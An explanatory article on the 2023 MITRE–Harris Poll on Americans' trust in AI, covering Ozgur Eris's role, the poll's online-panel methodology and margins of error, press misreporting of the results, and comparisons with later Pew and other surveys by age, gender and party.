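# Ozgur Eris and the 2023 MITRE–Harris Poll on American trust in AI

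## The poll, its sponsor and Ozgur Eris's part in it

In July 2023, 39% of American adults surveyed by The Harris Poll agreed strongly or somewhat with the statement "I believe today's AI technologies are safe and secure," down from 48% in November 2022. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, commissioned both surveys and announced the newer result in a press release, *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023). Ozgur Eris, who then headed MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center, commented on the poll in the trade press.

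### The sponsor and the pollster

MITRE is an engineering organization that does polling as a sideline. It operates six federally funded research and development centers, according to MITRE (2024). The government pays for such centers and an outside body manages them, so agencies get technical advice from people who are neither civil servants nor ordinary contractors. MITRE's centers serve agencies in aviation, defense, healthcare, homeland security and cybersecurity. MITRE also builds AI systems, for instance to catch tax fraud, and develops tests that help agencies check whether an AI product does what its seller promised.

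MITRE (2023) gave its reasons for running a poll in its slides on the November survey, published the following February. It argued that if people do not trust AI, they may accept it for little beyond film recommendations, and the country would then lose the larger benefits in medicine, transport and defense. MITRE hoped the answers would show which public concerns needed attention, where to invest, where government and industry could work together, and whether education might raise trust. Douglas Robbins, MITRE's vice president for engineering and prototyping, wrote in the slides that MITRE also wanted the findings to inform its own work.

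That last aim gives the sponsor a stake in some of the answers. In May 2023, when MITRE announced a new research partnership, Robbins said it had made AI assurance "a corporate priority". AI assurance means showing, throughout an AI system's life, that the system does what it should without unacceptable risk. One of the poll's statements was that industry should invest more in this work. MITRE was open about its interest, and that interest doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to read the statement's wording with some care.

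The Harris Poll has tracked American opinion since 1963 and now belongs to Harris Insights & Analytics, a market research and consulting firm. One of the firm's three main lines of business is public relations research, surveys that clients hope the press will report. MITRE bought its questions through an omnibus survey, in which several clients each pay for questions and Harris asks the same respondents all of them. On its page for the product, *Harris On Demand*, the company offers clients help "on everything from survey design to analysis" and promises data ready for public release.

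An omnibus survey is cheap and quick but covers each topic in less depth. In its slides on the November 2022 wave, MITRE reported five numbered questions. In three, respondents rated lists of statements or uses of AI, and the other two were about a White House document on consumers' rights. Respondents may well have answered other clients' questions first, and earlier questions can influence later answers. MITRE did not publish the rest of the questionnaire, so outsiders cannot check whether that happened here.

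### How Harris finds its respondents, and what that does to the margin of error

MITRE describes its method in a few lines on its *AI Trends* page. It gives the sample size and dates, and says it surveyed US residents aged 18 and over online and weighted the data "to ensure results are projectable to U.S. adults". The description omits the margin of error, how Harris recruited respondents, and which characteristics the weights were based on.

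MITRE's respondents had very likely signed up to take surveys. A statistics textbook's page on the company, Macmillan's *The Harris Online Poll*, describes the Harris panel as made up of volunteers, all of them internet users. Harris also used "opt-in" samples from ten suppliers for a methods test that it presented to fellow pollsters in May 2023, *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt-In Samples* (2023). Neither source mentions the omnibus that MITRE used, but online polls usually rely on volunteers. In a 2010 task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Link, Piekarski and colleagues noted that most online panels do not recruit by random selection.

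The alternative to an opt-in panel is one whose members the company picks at random and then invites, such as KnowledgePanel, run by the research firm Ipsos. According to a methodology note from Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), random selection gives a panel a measurable level of accuracy and a response rate that can be calculated, which opt-in panels lack.

To see why, take the usual formula. If a pollster draws *n* people at random and a share *p* of them agree with a statement, the 95% margin of error is

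1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.39 and *n* = 2,063, the figures for July 2023, this comes to about 2.1 percentage points. The formula covers only chance variation, which is how much the result would vary if the pollster drew the sample many times. It assumes that every adult had a known probability of being sampled, but nobody knows the probability that a given American joined one of Harris's panels. The 2.1 points would therefore measure how much the figure varies by chance among the kind of people who join, but not how those people differ from everyone else. A larger sample reduces the chance variation but doesn't correct for that difference.

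Random samples have a milder form of the same problem, because many of the people a pollster picks never answer. The economist Charles Manski complains that pollsters report only sampling error, and he proposes a "total margin of error" that would also include nonresponse (Manski 2024). MITRE gave no margin of error, which is arguably more honest than giving a bare "plus or minus 2" would have been. But it did mark differences between the two waves that were statistically significant at the 95% level, and such tests ordinarily assume random sampling too.

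Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. Harris compares its respondents with census figures, then counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily and people from overrepresented groups less. In the methods test, The Harris Poll adjusted for education, age by gender, race and ethnicity, region, household income, household size and marital status, and counted each person as no less than a fifth of a respondent and no more than five. For a different online poll that Harris ran in the same month as MITRE's, the Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll (2023) lists more adjustments, including employment, political party, ideology and how likely each person was to be online. Harris may have weighted MITRE's respondents the same way, but MITRE's published method does not confirm this.

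Weighting respondents unevenly makes a poll less precise. In the methods test, 8,524 respondents provided as much statistical information after demographic weighting as 6,589 equally weighted ones. If the same ratio held for MITRE's July sample, its 2,063 adults were equivalent to about 1,600, and the 2.1-point margin would widen to 2.4 points. This increase is small compared with the errors that weighting fails to remove.

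Harris measured some of those. After it matched its August 2022 volunteers to the census on all seven characteristics, 57.5% of them still described themselves as online "almost constantly", compared with 44.1% in the Pew Research Center survey that Harris used as its benchmark. The volunteers were also more Democratic (39.7% against 30.0%) and about half as likely to be Protestant. Harris then tried adding such traits to the weights. The best combination overall, party plus internet use, reduced the average error across more than 50 benchmark items only slightly, from 3.17 percentage points to 3.06.

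The surplus of heavy internet users is a problem for a poll about AI. These users have probably encountered more AI products than other adults and may be more comfortable with them, in which case 39% is too high an estimate of trust among all adults. They may also have seen more fake videos and read more alarming news, which would make the estimate too low. The published data don't show which effect is larger. But both of MITRE's waves came from the same Harris product and had nearly the same number of respondents, so any such bias should have affected them in roughly similar ways.

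### Three rounds of questions

MITRE calls the July 2023 survey its second on AI trends. It had in fact published answers from three dates.

| Field dates | Respondents | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| October 5–7, 2021 | 2,037 | In the slides of February 9, 2023, for comparison |
| November 3–7, 2022 | 2,050 | February 9, 2023 |
| July 13–17, 2023 | 2,063 | September 19, 2023 |

The 2021 round matters less than the table might suggest, because the February slides report its results only on five worries about AI, such as malicious use and lack of transparency. MITRE did not describe how it gathered those results. The slides give no 2021 figure for whether people thought AI safe and secure. The only figures on that question are from November 2022 and July 2023, and they cannot show whether a decline had begun earlier.

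OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, a little over three weeks after the November interviews ended. By the time MITRE published the results in February, the chatbot was famous, and Robbins and Rob Jekielek, managing director at The Harris Poll, both mentioned it in their comments on the slides. No respondent could have used ChatGPT before being interviewed, though a reader that winter could easily have taken the 48% as a reaction to it.

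MITRE has also confused the dates. Its *AI Trends* page attributes the 39% to the November 2022 survey in one paragraph and to July 2023 further down. The first attribution is a mistake, because the February slides give 48% for November. In a 2024 paper on AI assurance, MITRE still cited "a 2023 Harris poll" for the 48%, although the interviews took place in 2022 and the newer survey had superseded that figure.

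### Eris's career and role

Eris came to AI from research on how engineers think. An old faculty profile, *About Ozgur Eris*, was written when Eris was an associate professor of design and mechanical engineering at Olin College of Engineering in Massachusetts. Eris studied design cognition, or how people who design technical systems think and how that shapes what they make. Eris wanted to identify the basic mental processes involved, then build methods and software to help design teams work together better.

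In May 2023 the National Science Foundation gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a new AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (NSF AI-SDM), with MITRE as one of the partners. The institute develops AI to support decisions in fields such as public health and disaster management, and its mission includes people's perceptions of risk and trust. Eris, then MITRE's chief engineer for AI and autonomy, was to lead the work on adoption with a colleague, Paul Lehner. They would study why organizations, professionals and the general public adopt or reject AI-assisted decision making, including factors such as ethics, risk, equity and transparency. When MITRE announced the award, it cited the 48% from its November poll as evidence that such research was needed.

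So Eris was already working on a subject close to the poll's before the second wave began. By the time the press covered that wave, Eris was managing director of MITRE's Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Innovation Center, whose work includes AI assurance, the testing of AI systems, language technology and robotics. In an undated job advertisement, MITRE described the center's staff as "200 strong and growing".

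It is unclear whether Eris still runs the center. In April 2026 his staff page, *Ozgur Eris, Ph.D*, listed only the title "Subject Matter Expert", which he could hold alongside a management post or instead of one. The most recent work on the page was a June 2025 response to a government request for comments on AI research strategy.

Eris's part in the poll itself was limited, and there is no good basis for calling Eris the survey's author or designer. When MITRE released the July 2023 results, it quoted only Robbins and Jekielek. The same two supplied all the signed commentary in the slides on the first wave, where Eris's name does not appear. MITRE's published accounts of the method do not identify who wrote the questions. Harris staff may have helped, since the omnibus comes with an offer of design help.

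Eris is connected to the poll through an article in the technology magazine *Computerworld*, "With AI, there's a trust gap based on gender, age", which Hi-Network (2023) reposted. Its writer drew on three people, Jekielek, Robbins and Eris. Jekielek offered explanations for the decline and for the differences between groups, and Robbins, in words from the press release, called the public's reservations unsurprising. Eris explained what "AI assurance" refers to and why an AI system doesn't have it just because it works. None of Eris's quoted remarks deals with the percentages. MITRE quoted only Robbins when it pointed its own readers to the article.

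Robbins, Eris and colleagues published *AI Assurance: A Repeatable Process for Assuring AI-enabled Systems*, a paper on how to plan for assurance and maintain it over a system's life, in June 2024.

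## What changed between November 2022 and July 2023

Between the two waves, agreement with three of MITRE's statements about AI fell by 7 to 9 percentage points. The November figures come from slides MITRE published in February 2023, and the July figures from its press release that September. The last two columns give estimates of how large each fall could be, allowing for chance.

| Statement | Nov. 2022 | July 2023 | Fall | 95% interval, simple random samples | 95% interval, variance doubled |
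|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI technologies are safe and secure | 48% | 39% | 9 points | 6 to 12 | 5 to 13 |
| AI is advanced enough for mission-critical defense and national security uses | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 5 to 11 | 4 to 12 |
| AI's primary purpose is to assist, enhance and empower consumers | 71% | 64% | 7 points | 4 to 10 | 3 to 11 |

The November list had eight statements. MITRE's July release gave an overall change for only one of the other five. Agreement with that statement, that industry should invest more in AI assurance, rose by 11 points.

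Willingness to rely on AI for everyday tasks was 48% in November. For July, the release gives figures only by generation: 54%, 58%, 39% and 30%, from youngest to oldest. These average 45%, which is probably a little high because the generations differ in size. The same method gives 48% on another July question, for which MITRE published a total of 46%. So willingness probably fell too, to around 43 to 45%, but by less than belief in AI's safety.

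### Testing the nine-point fall

Harris questioned a different set of people in each wave, so the two results would have differed slightly even if no American had changed their mind. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of respondents, the 95% interval for the fall is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂).

For the safe-and-secure question, the first term under the square root is 0.48 × 0.52 / 2,050, or about 0.000122. The second is 0.39 × 0.61 / 2,063, or about 0.000115. The square root of their sum is 0.0154, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.030. The fall is therefore 9 points, plus or minus 3, which gives the table's range of 6 to 12. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since the difference before rounding could be anywhere from 8 to 10 points.

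This calculation assumes simple random samples. If weighting doubled the variance, the margin would be √2 times larger, or 4.3 points, and the interval would run from about 5 to 13. Doubling is an illustrative but fairly cautious assumption. In Harris's own methods test, demographic weighting raised the variance about 1.3 times. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives that poll's margin as 2.9 points. The formula for a simple random sample would give 2.1, so the variance was about 1.9 times what that formula assumes. For MITRE's interval to reach zero, the variance would have to be almost nine times what the formula assumes, so chance alone is not a believable explanation for the change.

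The interval does not account for bias in who joins an online panel. If both waves overrepresent the same kinds of people, subtracting one result from the other removes most of that bias, but some remains if those people reacted differently to the events of 2023. For example, Harris's methods test overrepresented heavy internet users by about 13 points. If trust fell twice as far among heavy users as among everyone else, a sample with that surplus would show a 9-point fall when the real one was about 8 points. This bias could distort the estimate, but it could hardly have produced the whole fall. The same calculation is not possible for traits that Harris did not measure.

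According to MITRE, the July survey also dropped some of the November questions and added others about chatbots and similar tools. In November, the safe-and-secure statement was part of the first question MITRE reported, ahead of the list of worries. If July's respondents were already thinking about cyberattacks and identity theft when they reached that statement, some may have been less willing to call AI safe.

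### What did not fall

Comfort with driverless ride-hailing hardly moved. In November, 52% of Gen Z adults, 53% of millennials, 33% of Gen X and 17% of baby boomers were comfortable with it. In July, the figures were 51%, 51%, 32% and 20%. These comparisons are rough because each generation is only part of the sample. With 500 people per generation in each wave, a figure near 50% would have to move by about 6 points to stand out from chance.

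The share of respondents comfortable with government agencies using AI to make decisions that affect them also seems to have held steady. It was 37% in November. The July figures by generation were 47, 45, 34 and 24%, which average 37.5%, or perhaps 36% when weighted by generation size.

General verdicts on AI fell while comfort with two specific uses stayed about the same. One possible reason is that respondents in the two waves had different products in mind when asked about "today's AI technologies". In November 2022 they might have thought of voice assistants and film recommendations, and in July 2023 of a chatbot that writes essays. A driverless taxi was much the same thing on both dates. If that is right, part of the 9-point fall comes from people judging something new rather than losing trust in something they had trusted before. The defense statement fits this explanation less well,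 because it refers to a particular kind of use and agreement with it still fell by 8 points.

On its trends page, MITRE writes of Americans' distrust of AI that it "has grown over time". Its own earlier results don't show steady growth. Between October 2021 and November 2022 the share of adults who were very or somewhat concerned fell on all five worries that MITRE compared:

- AI determining the actions of core infrastructure such as water and electricity: 77% to 63%
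- AI determining the actions of autonomous vehicles: 76% to 64%
- AI creating or expanding social bias: 73% to 62%
- lack of transparency around AI: 79% to 69%
- AI being used for malicious intent: 82% to 78%

The first four falls, of 10 to 14 points, are each larger than the later fall in the safe-and-secure answer. The July worries in MITRE's release can't be compared in the same way because they are worded differently. MITRE reported that 80% were worried about cyberattacks, 78% about identity theft and 74% about deceptive political ads, and none of these closely matches an item on the earlier list.

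### Checking the change against Pew's surveys

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Unlike MITRE's question on excitement and concern, Pew's includes "equally concerned and excited" as an answer.

| Pew field dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
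| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points in Pew's surveys over nearly the same months in which MITRE's safe-and-secure figure fell by 9. Harris surveys volunteers, while Pew recruits its panel through random sampling of home addresses. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 adults from that panel for the December 2022 round. Being concerned about AI is different from thinking it unsafe, but two pollsters with different recruitment methods found opinion growing more negative at the same time, which is better evidence of a real change than any significance test on MITRE's data alone.

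Pew's survey dates also help show when the change happened. The December 2022 interviews began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, and concern was still about where it had been a year earlier. It jumped at some point between then and August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) uses the heading "Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time" for the series. That is true from the first survey to the last, but almost all of the rise among adults as a whole took place in the roughly seven and a half months between two surveys. MITRE's second wave fell near the end of that period.

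MITRE found that worries about AI dropped sharply from 2021 to 2022, whereas Pew found that concern stayed flat. Differences in wording may account for some of this gap. Pew's 2021 question included a short explanation of AI that it later removed, and MITRE asked about specific dangers. MITRE also never described how it collected its 2021 answers, so the drop it reported deserves less confidence. Neither organization found that distrust rose before ChatGPT came out.

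Americans appear much less enthusiastic about AI when a poll lets them say they are equally concerned and excited. In July 2023, MITRE, which didn't offer that answer, found 54% more concerned and 46% more excited. About two weeks later, Pew found 52% more concerned, 10% more excited and 36% "equally" both. MITRE's 46% should therefore not be taken as the share of Americans who are enthusiastic about AI. The polls also asked about different things, AI's potential benefits and risks in MITRE's case and its growing use in daily life in Pew's, and Harris's panel may be keener on technology. So although Pew's excited and middle groups add up to 46%, this doesn't show that nearly everyone in the middle group would pick excitement if forced to choose.

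### Did ChatGPT cause the fall?

MITRE wrote in the title of its announcement that trust declined "amid" the release of consumer AI tools, which means only that the two happened at the same time. The subheading of TV Technology's *Survey*, a trade-press story based on the announcement, describes trust as declining "following the release of generative AI tools", which many readers will take to mean that the tools caused the decline.

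Rob Jekielek of The Harris Poll offered a less direct explanation in *Computerworld*. He said excitement about generative AI was overwhelming in late 2022 and early 2023, but people then spent much of 2023 discussing its possible harms and the lack of regulation, which "may have led to a decline in AI trust". In this explanation, people lost trust because of what they heard about AI, whether or not they had used it. Pew's results fit reasonably well, since concern did not jump in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release but had risen sharply by the following summer. They would fit equally well if people had tried chatbots over those months and been disappointed.

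Douglas Robbins of MITRE pointed to the potential impact on jobs, news about deepfakes (fake photos and videos made with AI), and the public's more direct use of consumer AI products. In a statement published in Axios' *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks*, Robbins added that chatbots had spread political disinformation and given dangerous medical advice.

All of these are plausible, but MITRE's published figures are little help in choosing between them. In July, 52% of employed respondents worried about AI replacing them in their jobs, but the November slides have no matching figure, so it is unclear whether that worry had grown. Concern about deepfakes was already at 77% in November, when 48% of respondents still thought AI was safe and secure. Support for regulation was above 80% that month, so the wish for more rules was not new, although people may have become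 more aware that few existed.

A further obstacle is that Harris interviewed two separate samples instead of the same people twice, so nobody knows which kinds of people changed their minds. The drop from 48% to 39% could have come entirely from people who had tried a chatbot, or entirely from people who had read alarming news and never used one. The July questions about chatbot use could separate users from non-users, but a gap in trust between them would be ambiguous without earlier answers from the same individuals, because people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it.

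In MITRE's November slides, Robbins noted that people more familiar with AI, such as the tech experts MITRE surveyed separately, were more likely to trust it, and suggested education as a way to build trust. Over the next eight months millions of people became familiar with AI, but trust fell. Both observations can be true, because tech experts differ from the public in many ways besides familiarity, but together they give reason to doubt that exposure to AI reliably raises or lowers trust.

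A pollster would have needed to interview the same people before and after ChatGPT's release, and record what they had used and read, to make a convincing case that it caused the fall in trust. Even then, people's choices about what to use and read may have depended on how much they already trusted AI. The timing makes it likely that generative AI and the debate about it contributed to the fall, but how much was due to the products and how much to the publicity is unknown.

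### How the press reported it

Reporters generally copied the main numbers correctly. The mistakes came in when they described what the numbers meant.

Axios reported in its headline that most adults don't believe AI's benefits outweigh its risks, based on the 54% who were more concerned about the risks than excited about the benefits. MITRE had asked which feeling was stronger, not whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A patient can be more frightened of an operation than excited about the result and still think it well worth having. The body of the Axios article gives the question accurately, but Fudzilla, a technology news site, ran much of the same material under the stronger title "Most Americans fear AI".

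PC Gamer's *A new survey finds the public are growing increasingly wary of AI* cites Axios but gives the safe-and-secure figure as "down 9%", although Axios had correctly written 9 points. A 9% fall from 48% would leave about 44%, but the figure fell to 39%, a drop of about 19%. The error therefore makes the change look about half as large as it was. *Computerworld* made the same error, as did MITRE, whose release gives the defense figure as "down 8%" a few lines away from a correct "down 7 points".

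*Computerworld* also reported that 52% of respondents believe AI will replace their jobs. MITRE's figure covered only employed respondents and measured worry. People often worry about things they think unlikely, so the share who expected to lose their job to AI could have been far smaller. The same article paired July's 39% with the 78% who worry about malicious use, which comes from the November 2022 wave. MITRE's trends page misdates the 39% to that wave and puts it beside the 78%, so the reporter may well have taken both figures from there.

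MITRE's own release contained a smaller error. Its sentence on government decisions lists millennials twice, first at 45% and last at 24%. The second figure must belong to baby boomers. Both TV Technology and *Computerworld* printed the sentence uncorrected, which suggests that nobody checked the numbers against the full results.

MITRE's framing also partly shaped the direction of the coverage. When the figure was 48%, MITRE (2023) had already titled its announcement "MITRE-Harris Poll Finds Lack of Trust Among Americans in AI Technology". The story was pessimistic in both waves, and the second wave also showed a decline.

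### Public opinion since July 2023

MITRE does not appear to have published the safe-and-secure question again. It used Harris's omnibus survey at least twice more, for other subjects. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,096 adults about transportation. Fewer than half expected AI and automation to have a positive impact over the next ten years, and nearly 30% expected harm. In February 2024 it surveyed 2,046 adults about the security of critical infrastructure (MITRE, 2024). The 39% figure is therefore more than three years old, and the trend is based on two data points.

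Among more recent national polls, the closest question is in a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*. In February 2026, 58% of Americans said they did not trust AI much or at all, and 35% said they trusted it "a fair amount" or more. The 35% does not show a further 4-point fall from MITRE's 39%, because YouGov's respondents rated how much they trusted AI, while MITRE's rated, on a different scale, whether they agreed that it is "safe and secure".

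In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, Labow reports, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a nearly identical 63% from February. These results show unease but don't measure trust, because a person might consider today's products safe and still want their makers to slow down. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, a danger well beyond those on MITRE's list.

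In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data to see how much wording matters. Wording considerably affected the size of the positive group, which was only 9% in both the Pew and Gallup surveys, where respondents could choose a middle answer. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

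A poll from early October 2026 is a partial exception. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favorable to AI and 45% unfavorable, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. One month's change in one poll could be noise, but it is still a reason not to extrapolate a steady decline from MITRE's two data points. Pew's series is another reason, because it shows that concern has barely changed since the summer of 2023.

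## How answers differed by age, gender, party and technical expertise

In the July 2023 wave, younger adults were much more enthusiastic about AI than older ones, and men were more enthusiastic than women. The table shows the results by generation from MITRE's press release.

| July 2023 | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI | 57% | 62% | 42% | 30% |
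| Willing to use AI for everyday tasks | 54% | 58% | 39% | 30% |
| Comfortable with government using AI for decisions that affect them | 47% | 45% | 34% | 24% |
| Support regulation of AI | 78% | 82% | 86% | 90% |

The 24% for baby boomers corrects the misprint in the release.

### Age and gender

The largest gap between adjacent generations is between millennials and Gen X, who differ by 20 points on excitement and 19 on everyday use. Gen Z and millennials differ by at most 5 points, which could be due to chance in groups this small.

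In the poll, 51% of men were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 40% of women. This 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because with roughly 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the sample, its margin of error is about 4 points, or 6 if weighting doubled the variance.

MITRE's release does not break down the safe-and-secure question by age or gender. *Computerworld* based its claim of a "trust gap based on gender, age" on questions about excitement and willingness to use AI. These are related to trust, but someone might happily use a chatbot every day and still think it insecure.

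A chart of MITRE's data in HolonIQ's *Survey of the US Population* (2023) shows that 38% of baby boomers worried about AI replacing jobs, compared with more than half of each younger generation. Many boomers had retired or soon would, so they had less to lose. Support for regulation rose with age, but nearly four in five Gen Z adults were in favor, only 12 percentage points below boomers.

### Party

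MITRE's release gives July 2023 results by party for only one statement, that making AI safe and secure needs a nationwide effort by government, industry and academia. Among Republicans, 82% agreed, as did 87% of Democrats and 85% of independents. Robbins accurately called this bipartisan support, but the statement gives people little reason to object because it doesn't mention what the effort would cost or which products it might hold back.

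In the November 2022 wave, MITRE also asked about particular uses of AI, and on those the parties differed.

| Comfortable with AI for, Nov. 2022 | Republicans | Democrats | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing federal benefits | 42% | 58% | 44% | 55% |
| Online chat with an automated doctor | 43% | 55% | 47% | 50% |
| Driverless ride-hailing | 29% | 43% | 30% | 41% |

The same respondents rated the importance of five principles from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as protection from unsafe systems. Republicans and Democrats were within 4 points of each other on every principle, even though the previous question had named President Biden as the Blueprint's source. They agreed on these protections despite disagreeing about which uses of AI they would accept.

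The party gaps may partly reflect differences in age and race. Driverless ride-hailing appealed to 55% of Black respondents but 29% of white ones, and to about three times as many millennials as boomers. Democrats are on average younger and less likely to be white than Republicans, which alone would produce some difference between the parties. MITRE did not publish results comparing groups such as white Democrats and white Republicans of the same age, so there is no way to tell how much of the party gaps age and race explain.

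The partisan pattern has since shifted. In Pew's surveys, which ask about AI in daily life, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021. By June 2025 the difference was gone, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew findings reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that in February 2026, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on society. An April poll of voters by Fox News (2026) found a wider gap, with 53% of Republicans viewing AI favorably and 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewing it unfavorably.

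Some of the difference between the parties probably depends on who governs. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to effectively regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points, to 74%. The presidency passed from Biden to Trump in that period, and people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. But Democrats are now also more likely than Republicans to doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly (65% against 53%), whereas the parties hardly differed on this two years earlier.

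RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) describes Ipsos data in which Republicans and Democrats hold largely the same views. In *The Gender Trust Gap in AI*, George and Manalese (2025) report that 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans in California opposed the federal government using AI in decisions that affect them. The gap was wider in MITRE's November 2022 poll, where Democrats were 16 points more comfortable than Republicans with AI processing federal benefits, though the questions and populations differ.

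### What the tech experts thought

MITRE's comparison of the public with tech experts comes from the November 2022 wave. According to MITRE's announcement, the experts answered a separate survey in October 2022. Neither the July 2023 release nor MITRE's trends page has figures for tech experts, so it is unknown whether their trust fell as the public's did.

| Agree, strongly or somewhat | Tech experts (Oct. 2022) | Public (Nov. 2022) | Gap |
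|---|---|---|---|
| I am willing to rely on AI for everyday tasks | 79% | 48% | 31 points |
| I am comfortable with government using AI for decisions that affect me | 65% | 37% | 28 points |
| Industry should invest more in AI assurance | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| AI is advanced enough for mission-critical defense uses | 73% | 54% | 19 points |
| Today's AI technologies are safe and secure | 66% | 48% | 18 points |
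| AI's primary purpose is to assist, enhance and empower consumers | 85% | 71% | 14 points |
| I am concerned about deepfakes | 89% | 77% | 12 points |
| AI should be regulated | 91% | 82% | 9 points |

MITRE defined "tech experts" as 200 people who work in technology, follow technology issues, read technology publications, attend conferences and belong to associations in the field. The label is generous, because the definition doesn't require any knowledge of AI. It also favors people who are enthusiastic about technology, since those who find it dull or worrying are unlikely to spend their free time reading about it.

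If the 200 were a random sample of such people, the margin of error on their 66% would be about 6.6 points, too small for chance to explain the 18-point gap with the public. But MITRE did not publish how it found them, whether it weighted their answers, how old they were, or how many were men. Technology workers are disproportionately male, and men in the general public were more comfortable with AI than women were, so gender could explain some of the gap.

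The tech experts agreed more than the public with all eight statements, including those expressing worry about AI. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and people with a strong interest in a topic may also be more likely to take a side. If either tendency added 9 points to each of the experts' answers, removing those points would eliminate the regulation gap but still leave a 22-point gap on everyday use. The evidence that experts are more willing to use AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more in favor of regulating it.

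Most tech experts both thought AI was safe and wanted it regulated. Since 66% held the first view and 91% the second, at least 57% must have held both. In July 2023, younger adults were enthusiastic about AI and slightly less likely than their elders to support regulation, but by the same arithmetic, at least 35% of Gen Z adults and 44% of millennials were both more excited than concerned and in favor of regulation. Evidently, people don't want AI regulated only because they distrust it. They may want rules for something they like and use, as most drivers do for cars.

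A later study surveyed people who more clearly qualify as experts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* used two 2024 surveys to compare 1,013 people who had written for or presented at 21 AI-related conferences with 5,410 members of the public. The experts were far more hopeful. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11%.

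Pew's two groups barely differed on regulation, though. Among the experts, 56% worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far, as did about six in ten of the public. MITRE asked whether AI should be regulated at all, so the results don't contradict each other, but Pew's later survey doesn't support the idea that experts want regulation more than other people do.

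Pew's experts are not a random sample either, and their answers represent only those who replied. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both groups know the field well, so the difference probably has more to do with where they work, or why they chose to work there, than with what they know. MITRE's tech experts all worked in technology, so their answers could also reflect their jobs, or their reasons for choosing them, more than their expertise.

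### Does familiarity explain the gaps?

Robbins hoped that education would build trust by making people more familiar with AI. Jekielek also cited familiarity to explain the July 2023 differences between groups. In *Computerworld*, he attributed women's lower trust to their knowing less about technology and using it less than men, and he described a similar pattern among older people.

This was a reasonable guess in 2023. Later surveys allow a better test because they record both people's knowledge or use of AI and their opinions of it.

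In a February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 29% of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI expected it to affect them positively, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. That supports Robbins's view, but the share expecting a negative effect was 31% in both groups. Only 12% of those who had heard a lot were unsure, compared with 24% of those who had heard a little. Knowing more about AI seems to go with having an opinion, often a favorable one, but not with expecting less harm. If education only moved people out of "not sure", it would do little to reassure those who are already worried.

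People can also use AI without trusting it much. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. That level of trust had hardly changed in a year, while Pew found that ChatGPT use rose from 34% to 44% of adults over about the same period.

The explanation does worst on age. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) has these results from the February survey:

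| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a negative impact on society | Expect a positive impact on society | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

Adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely as those over 65 to use chatbots, and they are the most pessimistic about AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Familiarity with AI and negative views of it both increased in every age group, and opinion worsened especially among young adults. In the April Fox News poll, more voters under 30 thought AI hurts than helps in every area the poll asked about.

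By contrast, the Ipsos data that RealClearPolling describes show younger voters as more comfortable using AI regularly and more excited than anxious. The two findings may be compatible, since a 25-year-old can enjoy what a chatbot does today and still dread what AI will do to the job market over 20 years, the period Pew asked about. None of these polls repeated MITRE's wording, so we can't tell from them whether Gen Z's 57% has fallen, or by how much. But they make it hard to argue that young people are favorable to AI simply because they use it.

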